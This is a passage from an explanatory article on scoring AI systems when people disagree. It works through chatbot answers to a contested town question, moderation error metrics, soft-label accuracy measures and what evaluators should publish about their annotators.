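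Small groups make this harder to check. If 60% of a group would say yes and a survey reaches 40 of its members, the survey result will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, so even a perfect model would appear wrong by that much. With 1,000 respondents, the typical error is just over 1 point. Dividing respondents by age, gender and religion together quickly produces groups of 40 or fewer, and a better score at that size may only mean that the model has fitted the noise.

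### When is matching the shares the right goal?

Matching is easiest to justify in research. A model that roughly predicts survey answers could help a pollster test a questionnaire or decide which groups to sample more heavily. Suh and colleagues propose it for these uses, not as a replacement for respondents, and its errors matter less if real people answer the final survey. A simulated town meeting needs residents who disagree in realistic proportions, so it makes sense to draw their opinions at random from the model's predicted distribution.

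Pew Research Center, whose surveys supply much of the data in these experiments, has tested AI substitutes for survey respondents to learn about them, but doesn't use them in its reporting. It says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. It also objects that the point of polling is to ask real people, an objection that would remain even if the estimates became more accurate.

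Another argument for matching is representation. If 40% of the public holds a view and a chatbot used by millions of people never expresses it, the chatbot may gradually make that view seem less normal. Answering in proportion to public opinion would avoid this across all conversations, but each user would see only one answer, chosen by a weighted coin toss. Someone who asked whether the city should ban cars would be told "yes" or "no", with no sign that another user had been told the opposite. Stating in the response what share of the public holds each view avoids this problem.

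Matching also reproduces popular mistakes. If 15% of a population believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model that matched them would say so to about one in seven people who asked. Wu and colleagues use vaccination as an example of a topic on which attitudes vary even though the medical evidence is clear. A health agency planning a campaign would need the 15% figure, but the distribution is a bad answer for someone asking whether the vaccine is safe, so a developer has to decide whether a user wants to know what people think or what is true.

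Finally, the developer has to choose which population the model should match. Suppose a policy has 80% support in one country and 20% in another, and the first country has nine times as many people. Overall support is 74% if each person counts equally and 50% if each country does. A chatbot's users are a third population, probably younger and richer than either country as a whole. Better survey data would make each figure more precise, but the developer would still have to choose among them.

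## Which score should an evaluator use for a contested question?

The best score depends on what the answer is for, and the choice can completely reorder a set of systems. Suppose a town asks 100 people whether to close its main street to cars. Of the 80 residents, 72 (90%) say yes. Of the 20 shopkeepers, 3 (15%) say yes. The overall split is 75 to 25. Someone then puts the question to four chatbots many times:

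- System 1 always says yes.
- System 2 says yes in 75% of conversations and no in the rest.
- System 3 always says that some people want to close the street and others want to keep it open.
- System 4 describes both positions and adds that 75% of people support closure, including 90% of residents but only 15% of shopkeepers.

| Score | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
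| Vote share, exact match | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 |
| VQA-style credit, full marks at a 30% share | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage of the two positions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance from all 100 people | 0.25 | 0 | no shares given | 0 |
| Distance from residents | 0.10 | 0.15 | no shares given | 0 |
| Distance from shopkeepers | 0.85 | 0.60 | no shares given | 0 |

The distances are total variation distances, so lower is better. For System 4 they compare the percentages in its text with the real ones.

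### Why the rankings reverse

Vote share ranks System 1 above System 2, because each "no" earns 0.25 points instead of 0.75. The VQA-style cap almost removes that penalty. If a 30% share is enough for full marks, "no" earns 0.83 with its 25% share, and System 2 loses only 0.04 overall. Distance from the population ranks System 2 first, because it compares all of System 2's answers with all the votes instead of marking each answer separately.

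System 2 matches the overall result perfectly only because its errors cancel. It says yes too rarely for the residents and far too often for the shopkeepers. System 1 is closer than System 2 to the residents' answers. Averaging each system's distances from the two groups doesn't settle which system is better, because the result depends on the weights. If every person counts equally, the systems nearly tie, with average distances of 0.25 for System 1 and 0.24 for System 2. If each group counts equally, System 2 is closer, at 0.375 compared with 0.475 for System 1.

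The weights also affect what a developer would build. If every person counts equally, the best fixed rate of saying yes is 90%, which matches the residents and ignores the shopkeepers. If the evaluator looks only at the worse-served group, the best rate is 52.5%, halfway between the two groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* concludes that no averaging rule is right for every purpose and that evaluators should choose one based on what they want to claim.

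Systems 3 and 4 score zero under exact matching because nobody in the survey wrote a sentence describing both sides. Coverage ranks them first because their answers do describe both sides. But coverage can't distinguish between the two systems, and it would give full marks to a chatbot that attributed the shopkeepers' views to the residents, an error that only a check of the stated percentages would catch.

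### Perception questions with many wordings

When people describe what they see in a picture, much of their disagreement is about wording. VQA accuracy suits questions about what a picture shows if the evaluator first merges answers that mean the same thing, such as "couch" and "sofa". A model trained on this score would learn to give common, safe answers, such as "beige" in the earlier sofa example.

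Uncapped vote share, calculated on the same merged answers, is a good second measure. "Beige" earned 0.90 under the capped score but only 0.30 by vote share. A large gap like this across a whole test suggests the model is relying on answers that a few people consistently give.

Yes/no questions need separate results. A high average on questions about furniture could otherwise hide poor performance on questions where people's answers conflict.

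### Moderation decisions

A moderator has to keep a comment or remove it, so describing the dispute is not enough. The weighted error that Kang and Mussmann proposed in 2026 suits this purpose because it grades a single verdict and uses the logarithm of the vote ratio to penalize mistakes on clear cases more heavily.

The score, called normalized excess cost, is the total weight of the model's mistakes divided by the total weight of all the comments. Take a test with two comments, one that all ten people called toxic (weight 2.40) and one that split them 6–4 (weight 0.34). A model that gets only the divided comment wrong has an error rate of 50% but a score of 12%. If it gets only the unanimous comment wrong, its error rate is still 50% but its score is 88%.

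Weighting errors by consensus can change how large an improvement looks. On the online comments, a fine-tuned language model had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 5.3% for the word-frequency classifier, but both had a weighted error of 1.8%. The language model's advantage was therefore on comments that had divided people, where an "error" means siding with the minority.

Training on the weighted error changed little in practice, though in principle it would teach a model to give the majority verdict and to concentrate on clear cases. Weighting the training examples reduced the weighted error from 4.2% to 3.6% on photographs of injured turkeys, raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on photographs of plants, and made no difference on the online comments. The score also ranked methods almost exactly as the ordinary error rate did, so it is more useful for describing a model's mistakes than for choosing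 between models.

The weights depend on the number of votes as well as on agreement, so three unanimous votes give a comment a weight of 1.39, while ten give it 2.40. Using the vote margin as a fraction of all votes avoids this problem and gave the word-frequency classifier a similar weighted error, 1.6%. A third formula, based on entropy, gave 0.9%, so a weighted error means little unless the evaluator also publishes the formula.

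The other, more serious weakness is that a mistake counts for little when the vote is split, as it will be if a comment insults a small group and mainly its members object. Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could use "low-cost" errors to excuse poor performance on content that affects groups with few annotators. They recommend checking whether agreement is systematically lower for content about particular groups. Unanimous votes can mislead too, since annotators with similar backgrounds may share a bias.

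The weighted error also treats a wrongful removal and a missed insult alike. Expected confusion counts, which Hakimi and colleagues used for German TikTok comments, keep them apart. If a share $q$ of people consider a comment hostile, then removing it counts as $q$ of a correct removal and $1-q$ of a wrongful one. Leaving it up counts as $q$ of a miss. Over a whole test,

$$\text{correct removals} = \sum_{\text{removed}} q_i, \qquad \text{wrongful removals} = \sum_{\text{removed}} (1-q_i), \qquad \text{misses} = \sum_{\text{kept}} q_i$$

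These counts make a good second measure, especially if the evaluator calculates them separately for comments about different groups.

Publishing the counts themselves is better than publishing only the F1 score that combines them. With soft labels, F1 for the hostile class is twice the correct removals, divided by the number of comments removed plus the sum of all the $q_i$. Removing another comment with soft label $q$ adds $2q$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 whenever $q$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.6, removing a comment that only 35% of people found hostile would raise the score. Training on this score could therefore teach a model to remove too many comments.

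The counts also depend on how the evaluator estimates $q$ from a few votes. Hakimi and colleagues tried two methods. One adds an imaginary vote to each side, so a unanimous 3–0 becomes 0.8, and a model that agrees with all three people is still counted as making 0.2 of an error. Even a perfect set of decisions would score well below 1, so readers need to know the highest possible score. The other method, Dawid–Skene, estimates how reliable each annotator is. It gives more decisive labels, but it can treat someone who sincerely and consistently disagrees as unreliable, so it is a poor choice when annotators differ in values.

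Hakimi and colleagues used these scores to compare classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels with classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from a language model. With labels from GPT-5.2, the winner was the same on the soft scores and the majority labels for all four kinds of classifier. With labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, the human-trained classifiers of two kinds were ahead by 0.001 and 0.011 on majority labels but behind on both soft scores. These differences are small and could be chance, but they show that the winner of a close comparison can depend on how the evaluator treats split votes.

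A platform that sends uncertain cases to human moderators should also check how confident its classifier is when it is wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors. Those trained on Qwen3.5's labels were that confident in 21–39% of their errors, so human moderators would see fewer of the mistakes.

### Simulating public opinion

For a simulated survey, the evaluator should compare the model's distribution with each group's real one. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose a version of this comparison that is easy to read. For each answer, soft accuracy takes the smaller of the human share and the model's share, then adds them up:

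$$\sum_k \min(p_k, q_k) = 1 - TV(p,q)$$

System 1 scores 0.75 for the whole town and System 2 scores 1. The idea comes from satellite mapping, where one patch of an image may be part land and part water. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (Harju and Mesaros, 2023) had earlier used the same approach to score systems against soft labels.

Scores based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence can make a bad prediction look good. Suppose a fifth system says yes only 45% of the time, so it gets the majority answer wrong. Its soft accuracy is 0.70, but one minus its Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.93. Kurniawan and colleagues prove that the divergence-based score can never be lower than soft accuracy. They recommend reporting both and relying on soft accuracy when people need to interpret the result. For ratings on a scale, Wasserstein distance is a better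 choice.

A model trained to match a population would learn to give each answer as often as that population does, which is more useful for simulating respondents than for answering ordinary users. Log loss is a safer training objective than soft accuracy, which rewards overconfidence when each question has only one person's vote. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets and found that ordinary log loss, on either soft labels or individual votes, usually gave the best results. Both methods beat training directly on the soft scores.

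The evaluator should also report missing answers, which an overall distance can hide. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of a group whose answers split 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose. A prediction of 60/30/10 has the same distance and includes all three answers. A simple measure is the percentage of people whose answer the model gives less than, say, 1% probability. It would be 10% for the first prediction and zero for the second.

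### Advice to a user

Someone who asks a chatbot whether the street should close probably wants to know the main arguments and who would be affected. The evaluator should score coverage and validity together, using positions that real people hold, so a model can't gain by padding its list. But System 3 gets full marks on both measures, so training on these measures would not teach a model to say how many people hold each view.

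The second measure should therefore be the accuracy of the stated shares, for the whole population and for each group. A grader could extract every percentage from the response, note whom it describes, and compare it with a survey. If the grader didn't penalize missing percentages, a model could avoid errors by never giving any. If it required a percentage in every answer, the model would learn to invent one when no survey exists. So the grader should reward real figures where they are available and an admission that the split is unknown where they aren't.

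Correct percentages don't guarantee a fair account of people's reasons. A chatbot could report that 85% of shopkeepers oppose the closure and then attribute this to a love of driving, when their real concern is deliveries. The best check is to ask some shopkeepers whether the chatbot's account matches their view.

This kind of test is rare. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found 29 works that had both a clear pluralistic aim and real human data to compare with. Four evaluated Overton pluralism, and none did so for a particular country or demographic group. The survey suggests asking several groups which positions they consider reasonable and recording who proposed and approved each one.

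### What to publish with the score

Evaluators should publish each person's labels, where privacy allows, with an anonymous identifier that stays the same across questions. Without identifiers, nobody can tell whether twenty harsh ratings came from twenty people or from one strict person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to create two simulated models, one as good as another sample of raters and one with 30% of its responses changed at random, and calculated how many ratings a test needed to tell the models apart.

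One of the researchers' datasets contains online comments that people rated in batches of 20. When the researchers ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to distinguish the models by accuracy, but it took 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. An evaluator who treats every rating as independent can therefore conclude that one model is better on far too little evidence.

The number of annotators per item matters as well. For conversations from the DICES safety dataset, Pandita and colleagues needed 5,000 ratings to separate the models by accuracy, but only 1,000 when they compared whole distributions and used 100 ratings per conversation. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, also found that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. However, 1,000 ratings at 100 each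 cover just ten conversations, which may be enough to detect random noise but can't represent the variety of conversations a chatbot has.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* reports, by contrast, that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. One rating per item can be enough to find the better system on average, and in Pandita and colleagues' tests it was also enough to measure accuracy on online comments. But one rating can't show how people divide on an item. An evaluator who wants to score distributions should collect at least ten ratings per item, even if this means using fewer items.

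A report should also explain how the evaluator chose the annotators and whom they excluded. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight people and kept six. They disclose that the six were predominantly white, all lived in Germany, and had not been screened for their politics. The strictest annotator labelled 37% of comments as hostile to immigrants, while the most lenient labelled 17.5%. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the strictest annotator labelled 65% as hostile, and nobody else labelled more than 33%. Choosing a different six people could have changed many of the labels on that topic.

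Evaluators need to report results separately for items that people agreed on and items that divided them. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, lists several ways to divide them, including by how much annotators agreed and by how unsure they said they were. Hakimi and colleagues' expert agreed with nearly all the crowd's unanimous labels but matched its majority on only 72% of split comments, so a model that scores 75% on split comments may be doing as well as a careful person. Pavlovic and colleagues replaced the original test labels for handwritten digits with new human ones. The same models' measured accuracy didn't change on images that people agreed about, but it rose by about three points on the harder images.

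The human shares are estimates, so they need error ranges. If the 100 people in the town were a random sample, the true level of support would probably be between 66% and 82%. For the shopkeepers, with only 20 answers, the range is about 5% to 36%. System 2 is clearly wrong about them, since it would be off by at least 0.39 anywhere in that range. For the residents, the table gives System 1 the lower distance, but the survey results aren't precise enough to show which system represents them better. Their true support is probably between 81% and 95%, and System 1 is closer than System 2 only if that support is above 87.5%.
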